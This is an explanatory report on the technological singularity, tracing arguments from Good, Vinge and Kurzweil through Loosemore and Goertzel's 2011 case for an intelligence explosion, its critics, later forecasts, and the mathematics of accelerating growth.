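# The technological singularity: how an intelligence explosion could happen, what could slow it, and how humanity could respond

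## What the words mean and where the idea comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machines drive change too fast for humans to follow or predict. Most accounts of how it could begin rely on a feedback loop in which people build machines that are good at designing machines, those machines design better ones, and progress outpaces the people who started it. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later developed the idea into its current forms, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

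### The argument from machine design

Good, a statistician, gave the loop its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His argument takes only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
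4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last thing people need ever invent, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Some later quotations omit the proviso about docility, including the one in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's reconstruction that otherwise fills in much of what Good left unsaid. One gap is that step 3 doesn't specify what "better" is relative to. Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. Because humans designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

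The five steps yield a rising sequence, but they don't determine how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Intelligence could keep rising without ever passing a certain level, just as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on never reaches 2. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that there might be such a ceiling, which would leave people with machines useful only for jobs such as searching large stores of information. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but gave little reason for thinking so.

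So the argument is conditional. In Chalmers's version, AI must first reach human level, then surpass the most intelligent human, then become as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate prevention stops capable designers from using their abilities. The reasoning also assumes that intelligence can be compared across systems, which a critic may deny. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel later defended the stronger claim that an explosion is probable.

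Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built before the end of the century. His errors about timing don't undermine the mechanism he described. He was more accurate about the machine's form. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry," and the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks.

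### The limit to prediction

While Good asked what machines could do, Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, drew a conclusion about what people could know. The dictionary entry *Singularity* traces the usage to his January 1983 piece for *Omni* magazine, which compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no outsider can see into. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took him to mean ordinary progress, not the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered essential to the idea.

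His case rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. At that point "our models must be discarded". He worried more about a difference in the quality of thought, which he suspected would be the important one between people and superhuman machines. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, for example, would probably not arrive at any human insight.

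Taken literally, the claim is too strong, and Vinge did not keep to it. He went on to discuss possible outcomes, including human extinction and a world in which machines of roughly human ability serve as components of larger minds. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that even a superintelligent system would face physical limits and limits on what any computation can achieve. A narrower claim still holds, that people cannot forecast in detail the inventions and choices of minds much more capable than their own.

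Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was not going to happen, he expected hardware improvement to level off early in the 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex chip design. Hardware kept improving, and according to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 50% a year for six decades.

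### Extrapolating from history

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from the historical record. He argued that technology, like biological evolution, uses the products of one stage to create the next, so each advance speeds up the next. A technology that works also attracts more money and effort, which raises the growth rate further. When one approach reaches its limits, another takes over, and he expected ever-smaller transistors to reach theirs by 2019.

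His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. The time it took that speed to double fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a smooth doubling every ten years gives about 14,800 years. But the estimate assumes that progress in general has a single measurable rate, which is doubtful.

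The record is mixed even for computers. Kurzweil was right that exponential growth would continue for decades. He also claimed that the growth rate itself keeps climbing, which fits poorly with the steady long-run figure that Genewein and colleagues use. They put growth at 1.5 times a year, which means a doubling about every 20 months.

Kurzweil's singularity is also a different event from Good's. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expected humans to merge with their machines instead of falling behind them. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his law, reports his predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 the merger will have increased human intelligence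 a billionfold. He also rejected Vinge's view of the singularity as an opaque wall, writing that humans have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life beyond it.

### Three meanings of one word

"Singularity" can therefore refer to a limit to prediction, to a fast rise in machine intelligence, or to a mathematical infinity.

The limit to prediction depends on who is observing. Kurzweil makes this explicit when he describes the break in history as one that unenhanced humans would perceive. Chalmers treats a fast rise in machine intelligence as the core meaning of "singularity", and that rise does not depend on the observer.

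Some equations for technological growth reach infinity in a finite time. Chalmers illustrates this with an argument that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The model therefore fits infinitely many doublings into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). No physical computer could do this, so the assumptions must fail at some earlier date. Genewein and colleagues expect the curve in any finite system to bend into an S shape well before the four years are up. Kurzweil's own growth rates stay finite throughout.

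These things don't have to happen together. Machine intelligence could improve over many generations that each take a decade, without growth ever becoming infinite and with plenty of time for people to follow what was happening. Change could also become too fast for people to understand even if growth were only exponential.

Public usage in 2026 is looser than any of this. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that AI had entered the singularity (Mullick, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*). In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The two statements can hardly both be true in the same sense, and Sanders notes that the word has no agreed measurable threshold. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, found Silicon Valley's leaders using it for a turning point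 at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up with.

This report uses *technological singularity* in a sense close to that last one, to mean a period of machine-driven change too fast for humans to follow or predict, whether or not the equations include an infinity. *Intelligence explosion* means a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines, and *singular growth* means growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a model. An intelligence explosion is the most discussed route to a technological singularity, but whether it would lead to one depends on how fast it runs and how far it spreads beyond computing.

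### The vocabulary of AI progress

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from a very large set of adjustable numbers rather than from rules programmers wrote by hand. *Training* the model means repeatedly giving it examples or tasks and adjusting the numbers until it performs well. *Running* the model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a job. Training a leading model is an enormous one-time expense, and each use afterwards costs far less.

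Both need *compute*, or computing power, meaning chips and the arithmetic operations they perform. Developers also use compute to run experiments that test new ideas. A trained model, unlike a human expert, is easy to copy, so a company with enough chips can run thousands of instances at once. This difference matters a great deal to arguments about machines doing research.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance a fixed amount of compute yields. It rises when researchers find better ways to design or train models. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model as good as AlexNet, a well-known 2012 model for recognising objects in photographs, has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. Most of the gain came from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs.

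*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means a system about as capable as a skilled human across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and Genewein and colleagues use the median human as their threshold. *Superintelligence* (ASI) means a system more capable than large organisations of humans across most intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Good set a lower standard, comparing his machine only with individual people. A program that beats every human at the board game Go but does nothing else is neither an AGI nor an ASI.

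*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is the process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build AI that is better still. News reports, including Sanders's, often reserve the term for an AI that improves itself without any human input. The broader sense is more useful because the process can partly begin while people still make the main decisions. For example, an existing model may write or select the training data for its successor.

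### Effective compute

Progress in AI has had several sources at once, and *effective compute* is a way of combining them into one number. Genewein and colleagues use three growth factors:

| Source of growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| Better chips: more compute per dollar | 1.5 |
| More spending on computing hardware | 2.5 |
| Better algorithms: more performance per unit of compute | 3 |

The factors multiply because each acts on the result of the others. A developer that spends $100 million on chips in one year might get 100 units of compute. If it spends $250 million the next year, and each million buys 1.5 units instead of one, it gets 375. Better algorithms let each unit do three times as much work, so those 375 units do as much as 1,125 would have the year before. That is growth of 11.25 times, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. The growth in hardware alone, 3.75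 times, is close to the roughly fourfold annual growth in compute for the largest training runs over the past decade.

Tenfold annual growth compounds to a thousandfold in three years and ten billionfold in ten. The estimate is deliberately cautious, and changing one factor alters it a lot. Genewein and colleagues also cite work that puts algorithmic gains at about six times a year, which by itself would raise the total to 22.5 times a year. But spending cannot grow by 2.5 times a year indefinitely. If it stopped growing, they estimate that better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. At fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

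Effective compute measures an input, though, not intelligence. If each step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth a year raises ability by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, the same growth makes ability increase exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think it is impossible to say definitely how ability depends on effective compute, and much of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion depends on the answer.

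By December 2026 AI systems were doing research-level work in several fields. Genewein and colleagues collect several examples. AI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. In another run, AI proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones, and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI also translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that would let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and it drafted the repairs. Work at this level still took a great deal of money and compute. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count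 as AGI, and they say the automation of AI research has only just begun.

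## Loosemore and Goertzel's case that an explosion is probable

Good gave a reason to expect an intelligence explosion but said little about what might slow one down. The futurist Anders Sandberg raised that question in January 2011 on the Extropy mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical technology. At a recent workshop, he had noticed that people disagreed about how fast machines would improve themselves, yet were confident in their views. Some expected the process to outpace society so much that one system would dominate, while others thought it would be slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. Sandberg asked which factor would limit the speed most and suggested seven: economic growth, available investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and delays due to the speed of light.

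Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel were AGI researchers, and Goertzel had helped to popularise the term "AGI". In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), they replied to all seven items and concluded that none was likely to prevent an explosion.

### The premise

Their argument has one prerequisite, an AGI that can understand its own design. A machine that could only run a household might count as generally intelligent, but humans would still be doing the research and progress would continue at its usual pace. They argue that the explosion starts when an AGI is good enough to work in an AI laboratory.

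"Probable" in the paper's title means probable once such a machine exists. Loosemore and Goertzel don't argue that anyone will build one, so a reader who expects AGI to take centuries could accept everything they say.

Other writers place the start much earlier. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, suggests that superintelligence has arguably been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that "intelligence explosion" could sensibly cover a longer history like this, but they reserve the term for the part that begins with AGI, which they consider different in kind.

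### How big and how fast

Loosemore and Goertzel write 1H for human-level intelligence and ask whether an AGI could get from there to 100H or 1,000H. They admit that nobody has a precise measure of general intelligence that extends beyond humans, so the numbers are rough. To illustrate 1,000H, they imagine an AGI that starts the day with high-school physics and has invented relativity by the end of it. A day at 1,000 times human speed contains about 2.7 years of thinking. Einstein took about nine years after leaving school to develop relativity, which would take a little over three days at that speed.

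The example treats the whole thousandfold gain as speed. A system can also improve by thinking more deeply, meaning that the mechanisms behind its thoughts get better. Loosemore and Goertzel think depth is harder to increase and may have limits that nobody understands. They consider speed more dependable because engineers have long been making hardware faster. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a similar case in the same year and also put the high speed of software minds first among her reasons.

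Relying on speed makes the case easier to defend but limits what it can establish. Loosemore and Goertzel also describe their target as an AGI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, and speed alone would not produce that. A mouse thinking a thousand times faster would still not learn algebra, a point Vinge made about dogs. A human-level mind at that speed would be an extremely productive researcher, but a patient human might eventually have all the same ideas.

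Loosemore and Goertzel do not require the rise from 1H to 1,000H to be fast. They would call it "an explosion of sorts" even if it took a century. In one of their examples, the first AGI takes five years to double its intelligence, perhaps because it runs on an expensive and unusual supercomputer whose owners move slowly. In another, it takes two months because it is open-source software running on ordinary hardware. Reaching 1,000H requires about ten doublings, so at a constant doubling time the rise would take fifty years in the first case and twenty months in the second.

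This generosity matters because governments could do a great deal in fifty years, and people might be able to keep up with change at that pace. Most of the paper's arguments support only the claim that a 1,000H system would arrive at some point after AGI, which is much weaker than the claim that it would arrive within two years.

### Money

Loosemore and Goertzel argue that once somebody demonstrates a working AGI, it will attract investment however fast or slowly the economy is growing. Governments would fear being beaten by rivals and might organise their economies around developing it, as the United States did on a smaller scale with the Apollo programme. The software industry, banks and armed forces would have immediate uses for the technology, and their spending would support further research.

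Loosemore and Goertzel worried more about the period before any demonstration. AGI research attracted little money in 2011, and a lack of investment might have prevented anyone from ever building a convincing prototype. They thought such a "permanent winter" was too unstable to last. They were right, since some of the world's largest companies now fund the pursuit of AGI.

The reply addresses people's willingness to pay, but it is less convincing about what money can buy at short notice. A country that devoted its whole economy to AGI would still have only the factories and power stations it had already built, and building more takes time.

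### Hardware and software

The amount of hardware matters mainly because it limits how many copies of an AGI can run at once. An AGI that had mastered a field could be copied into a community of experts as soon as there were machines to run them. If the first AGI needed a world-class supercomputer, Loosemore and Goertzel thought that a massive effort might supply hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years. They expected this shortage to slow only the early stages. As hardware became cheaper, more copies would run, the copies would design better hardware, and this feedback would eventually produce an explosion.

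That last step needs more support than they give it. Feedback builds only if each round of improvement helps enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next. Forethought, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, points out that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it neared any physical limit. Loosemore and Goertzel look mostly for hard barriers, but a gradual slowdown could stop an explosion without one.

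Loosemore and Goertzel respond to the concern about software complexity by arguing that if an AGI found its own program too complicated to improve, it could leave the program alone and build faster hardware to run it on. They also expect an AGI to be better placed than a human programmer, since it could connect directly to programming tools and to systems that check code for errors. But they say their case does not depend on this, because faster hardware could still speed up the AGI.

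### Bandwidth, light and quantum computing

Bandwidth is the rate at which information can move, either between AGIs or inside one. Loosemore and Goertzel expect bandwidth between AGIs to cause little trouble, because research divides into many separate problems. Communication would limit research only if AGIs sat idle waiting for a free channel.

Bandwidth could be a more serious problem inside a single AGI. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of a working memory in which every part has to connect to every other. A memory with 100 parts needs 4,950 links and one with 1,000 parts needs 499,500, so ten times as many parts need about a hundred times as many links. This could limit how deeply a system thinks. They again appeal to speed, since neurons exchange signals roughly once a millisecond and electronic parts doing the same job could go far faster before bandwidth became the obstacle.

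Loosemore and Goertzel answer the objection about the speed of light in the same way, and simple arithmetic supports them. A brain-like machine running a thousand times faster than a brain would exchange signals every microsecond. Light travels about 300 metres in that time, so the machine could fill a large building. At a million times the speed of a brain, light would cover only 30 centimetres between signals, and delays would start to matter even in a machine the size of a head. Their answer therefore holds from 1H to 1,000H for a single compact system, but less well for one spread across continents. A delay of a twentieth of a second between two data centres would feel like fifty seconds to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one.

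In an earlier survey, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) included energy dissipation among the physical constraints on very powerful computers. His 2011 list does not mention energy or heat, and neither do Loosemore and Goertzel's replies.

Loosemore and Goertzel also consider the objection that human-level intelligence might require a quantum computer. They know of no evidence that the brain uses quantum effects in a way relevant to thought, and such effects seem unlikely to survive in something as large and wet as a brain. Even if the brain did use them, a different method might achieve the same result on an ordinary computer. Engineers were already working on quantum hardware, so needing it would only delay the explosion. They dismiss the more exotic proposals, in which thought depends on quantum gravity or on computation beyond the reach of known physics,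 as scientifically unsupported speculation.

### Slow experiments and the coincidence argument

Loosemore and Goertzel's replies on software, internal bandwidth and the speed of light all rely on faster hardware. They acknowledge that an AGI would need a laboratory and experiments to invent that hardware, and that some of the experiments would be slow. Much of their case therefore depends on how they deal with experiments.

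They begin by conceding a good deal. Nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, and some experiments may be just as impossible to hurry. Others may only look slow. An AGI studying how chips form might not need to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, for example, if it could devise tiny experiments that gave the same information sooner. Nobody can know in advance which experiments are of which kind. To get past this uncertainty they offer a more general argument:

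1. Skilled scientists are scarce and expensive, and this holds research back today.
2. If experiments were also running as fast as they possibly could, research would have reached two separate limits at the same time.
3. That would be an implausible coincidence.
4. So faster experiments are possible, and more intelligence would find them.

Loosemore and Goertzel also observe that companies complain about the cost of research staff, not about nature being too slow. They think it obvious that doubling the number of scientists would lead to some faster experimental methods.

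Loosemore and Goertzel apply the same reasoning to the speed of light. The brain is slow because evolution had to build it from fluid-filled tubes and slow molecular gates. For light-speed delays to block an explosion, they would have to limit an electronic version of the same design almost as soon as it overtook the brain. Here the argument is sound, because the limits set by biochemistry and physics are independent and anyone can roughly calculate the gap between them.

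Scientists and experiments are different, because research managers deliberately balance spending on the two. If another million dollars of equipment would produce more than another million dollars of salaries, a sensible manager buys the equipment, and keeps shifting money until an extra dollar would do equal good in either place. It is therefore no coincidence that scientists and equipment are both scarce in a well-run laboratory. Complaints are poor evidence too, because managers discuss things they can change, such as salaries, and rarely things they can't, such as the growth rate of crystals.

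If a laboratory spends half its budget on scientists and half on equipment, and AGI makes scientific thinking almost free, the laboratory can double its experiments by spending the savings on equipment. Any further gain has to come from better minds designing better experiments. That gain may be very large, as Loosemore and Goertzel expect, but it depends on how well intelligence can replace experiments, which the coincidence argument cannot establish.

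Even setting budgets aside, the argument shows at most that experiments have not reached their speed limit now, with research at 1H. A limit anywhere between 1H and 1,000H would stop the climb, and that range is wide enough that it would be no coincidence for the limit to fall inside it. Loosemore and Goertzel place the limit "further up the road, out of sight", and they concede that they have no solid basis for guessing where.

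Their best-known image depends on this point. They write that a 1,000H AGI might bring the next thousand years of science and technology in a single year, assuming that physical experiments do not become a significant limit. That assumption is demanding. If a research project alternates between thinking and waiting for results, making the thinking a thousand times faster does not shorten the waiting, so the project as a whole speeds up by less than a thousand times.

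| Share of the original project spent waiting | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |

If waiting takes up a tenth of the project, a year brings about ten years of science. That would still transform the world, but it is a hundredth of the progress the image suggests. An AGI could do better by shortening the waits or running many experiments at once. Most experiments in AI research are computations, so the waiting there depends largely on how much computing power is available.

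Early in the paper, Loosemore and Goertzel warn that too many factors interact for any reliable conclusion. By the end, they write that the step from AGI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". Their replies to objections fit the earlier statement better. They show that several popular objections are weak, but on the question of experiments they show only that nobody knew the answer.

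### Readers' objections

Soon after the paper was published, a commenter in a forum thread about it, *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, raised a mathematical difficulty that Loosemore and Goertzel had left out. Designing chips involves NP-complete problems. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most experts believe that none exists. The commenter's examples were graph colouring, which arises in organising a computer's memory, and the travelling salesman problem, which arises in laying out circuits. If better chips require solving ever larger problems of this sort, each generation of hardware will help less in designing the next.

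A program that tries every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices must examine 2ⁿ cases. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The objection therefore weakens the retreat from software to hardware, but it is far from decisive. Engineers rarely need the best possible circuit, and approximate methods often find a very good one quickly. The commenter had also become less sure that the barrier was as bad as it had once seemed.

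Another participant doubted that extra thinking time would speed up discovery much. A fast mind can read the existing literature sooner, but new data requires contact with the world and a good deal of luck. An AGI would also have to invent clever micro-experiments, using the slower methods already available, before they could speed up its research. This suggests a slow start, which Loosemore and Goertzel's generous definition allows. It doesn't rule out an explosion, since each improvement could still help with the next.

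Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, challenged the premise in a commentary published with the 2012 reprint of Loosemore and Goertzel's paper. He noted that humans don't understand their own design and might build an AGI without understanding its design either. If it were a neural network, with no readable program, even the AGI might not know how it worked. He also thought a team of AGIs was more likely to set off an explosion than a single machine.

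Bishop's point about neural networks has held up, since the leading AI systems turned out to be neural networks. But it weakens the wording of the premise more than the argument. Human researchers regularly improve neural networks without being able to explain most of what happens inside them. They change the structure, the data or the training method, and then test the result. An AGI could work in the same way, and Loosemore and Goertzel's argument requires only an AGI that can do a researcher's job. However, a machine that improves itself by trial and error needs a great many trials, so if Bishop is right, the argument depends even more on the speed of experiments.

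Bishop was also sceptical about speed. If humans created another intelligence, they would be the only known case of one intelligence creating another, and by his count it had already taken them about 50,000 years. He wrote, "Development? Probably. Explosive development? Who knows?" The 50,000 years are weak evidence against an explosion, however, because human researchers cannot copy themselves or speed up their own thinking. Salamon had already argued that the slow pace of technology today does not guarantee a slow pace once digital minds exist. Bishop's stronger complaint is that Loosemore and Goertzel never say how fast an explosion has to be.

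### Goertzel's later forecasts

Goertzel has since given much more specific dates. In 2024 he expected human-level AGI in three to five years, according to TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), he wrote that it would probably arrive around 2029, possibly a little sooner, though not through larger versions of today's language models alone. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), he told Liron Shapira that he still favoured 2029 but allowed for a range of 2027 to 2032.

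He told Shapira that an AGI should be well beyond human level within six to twelve months of reaching it. It could rewrite its own software to use its existing hardware 10 to 100 times more efficiently, and modest changes to chip factories might multiply that gain by roughly another 100 over a further year or two. The total would be a gain of 1,000 to 10,000 times within about three years at most, whereas the 2011 paper had allowed for as long as a century.

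The order of events has also changed. In 2011, software was an obstacle that an AGI could get around by building faster hardware. Now software comes first, and the opening stage needs no new chips. This strengthens the argument, which no longer depends on fast hardware research. But his reasons for expecting such a large gain are weak. He points to how well current models program and do mathematics, and to how poorly optimised ordinary software such as Linux is. Waste in an operating system is little evidence of waste in an AI model. Also, a tenfold gain in efficiency would allow ten times as many copies, or faster ones, without necessarily producing a mind ten times as capable.

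In Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, Goertzel argued that an AGI would improve itself more easily than a human could, because it could inspect its own memory and code, copy itself, alter the copy and run it on another machine to see what happened. This partly answers Bishop, since an AGI could test changes without fully understanding itself. Goertzel also said that AI tools already let him prototype research ideas 20 to 50 times faster. He had written about ten test programs before breakfast, each of which would once have taken half a day. But prototyping is only one part of research, so the overall gain depends on how long the other parts take.

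Goertzel told Shapira that he chose six to twelve months, rather than the one week he would otherwise have said, because an AGI might be cautious about altering its own mind. *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, by Keumars Afifi-Sabet, reports that he made a similar exception in 2024, when he said that radically superhuman AGI could follow within a few years unless the AGI held back its own development. His estimate therefore depends partly on a guess about how cautious an AGI would be, and he worries that an arms race between countries would remove that caution.

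Goertzel's record of predicting dates is hard to judge. Around 2007 he gave talks under the title "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". Ten years passed without AGI, and he now says humanity did not try. He also has a stake in the outcome, since he is building his own AGI and told Shapira he thinks he can build it before the large companies do.

By September 2026 some people believed that AGI had already arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said so after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition or a test. It also reported Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. Astra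 scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. These are impressive results on a test of general reasoning, but Loosemore and Goertzel's premise specifically requires an AI that can do the work of a skilled AI researcher.

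## The mathematics of accelerating growth

Loosemore and Goertzel left open how fast an intelligence explosion would be. The answer depends largely on how much each gain in capability speeds up the next one, and a single equation covers the main possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is AI capability on some numerical scale, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. The growth exponent p determines how much a more capable AI speeds up progress. When p is 0, capability does not affect the speed of improvement. When p is 1, an AI twice as capable improves twice as fast, and when p is 2, it improves four times as fast.

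### Below, at and above 1

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 per year, which makes A double every year when p is 1.

| p | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold rise | Millionfold rise | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.07 years | 3.7 years | 21.5 years | 107 years | never |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.93 years | 0.27 years | 5.4 years | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |

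The three curves are hard to tell apart during the first doubling. After that, at p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. At p = 1 the doubling time stays constant, which is exponential growth. At p = 1.2 each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them add up to only 7.2 years. This curve is a hyperbola, and it passes every finite level before that date.

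Any p above 1 has this effect. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote that he was surprised to get an infinity just by setting p to 2, and then found that values barely above 1 also produce one, but later. At p = 1.01, the example above reaches infinity after 144 years. It takes 9.6 years to grow a thousandfold, only slightly less than at p = 1, so crossing the threshold makes little difference for a long time. In AI research, p depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

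### A hyperbola that stopped fitting

The best-known forecast from this kind of curve is about human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population estimates. Their curve was close to the growth equation with p = 2 and reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population.

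On such a curve, population doubles whenever the time remaining halves. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, 66 years before the curve reaches infinity, so the curve gives 6 billion by 1993, 12 billion by about 2010 and 24 billion by about 2018. The actual population a month before the curve's end date was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

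The curve also had a plausible mechanism. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes the economist Michael Kremer's version, in which more people produce more inventions, and inventions let the land feed more people. Doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, so the number of people added each year quadruples, which is what p = 2 means. But Sandberg notes that population has not fitted the hyperbola since 1970. Better technology no longer led to more births, because richer families chose to have fewer children. AI systems that do research would multiply by being copied, so falling birth rates would not slow their growth, though other limits could.

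A single exponent probably never described the whole record either. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, which uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko reports that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, then gradually began to grow faster than that, and accelerated again around 1700. Sandberg also describes work by the economist Robin Hanson, who found that a few exponential eras fitted the history of world output better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, with fairly abrupt shifts between eras. On that reading, past acceleration came from rare changes in how the economy worked, and growth was less smooth than a hyperbola implies.

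### Machines that speed up their own improvement

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modeled the feedback loop with two equations. The first describes a community of computer scientists, part human and part artificial, which grows as fast as money can buy more AI. The second describes the computing power a dollar buys, which grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of that community. With human researchers alone, computing power per dollar doubles every four years. Once AI has doubled the size of the community, the doubling time falls to two years. Each process speeds up the other, and in the model the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date.

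That date depends only weakly on spending. Solomonoff calculated that if the first year's spending could buy AI equal to the whole human community, growth would reach infinity in about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long. These times are counted from when machines have roughly human ability and are cheap enough to buy in large numbers.

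Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite either. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the likely weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling, since they had done so only because engineers repeatedly found radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought that growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in the 11-year version.

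Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how strong the feedback has to be. In his model, computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, and knowledge makes computers more powerful. He first assumed that every new idea multiplies computing power, which makes it reach infinity in a finite time. He considered this too optimistic, because many ideas make earlier ones obsolete, so he weakened the link. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If knowledge increases both the number of computers and the power of each one, total power rises with the square of knowledge, p is 2, and computing power again reaches infinity in a finite time.

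### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, though these results might suggest otherwise. A 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, overlooks this possibility. It argues that machine intelligence cannot grow faster than exponentially because its growth rate cannot become infinite.

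Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. One example is dA/dt = A log A, in which A's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the natural logarithm of A. That logarithm rises slowly, from 6.9 when A is a thousand to 13.8 when A is a million, so the doubling times shrink slowly too. If A starts at 2, successive doublings take roughly 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, in suitable units of time. The sum of that series eventually passes any number, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long.

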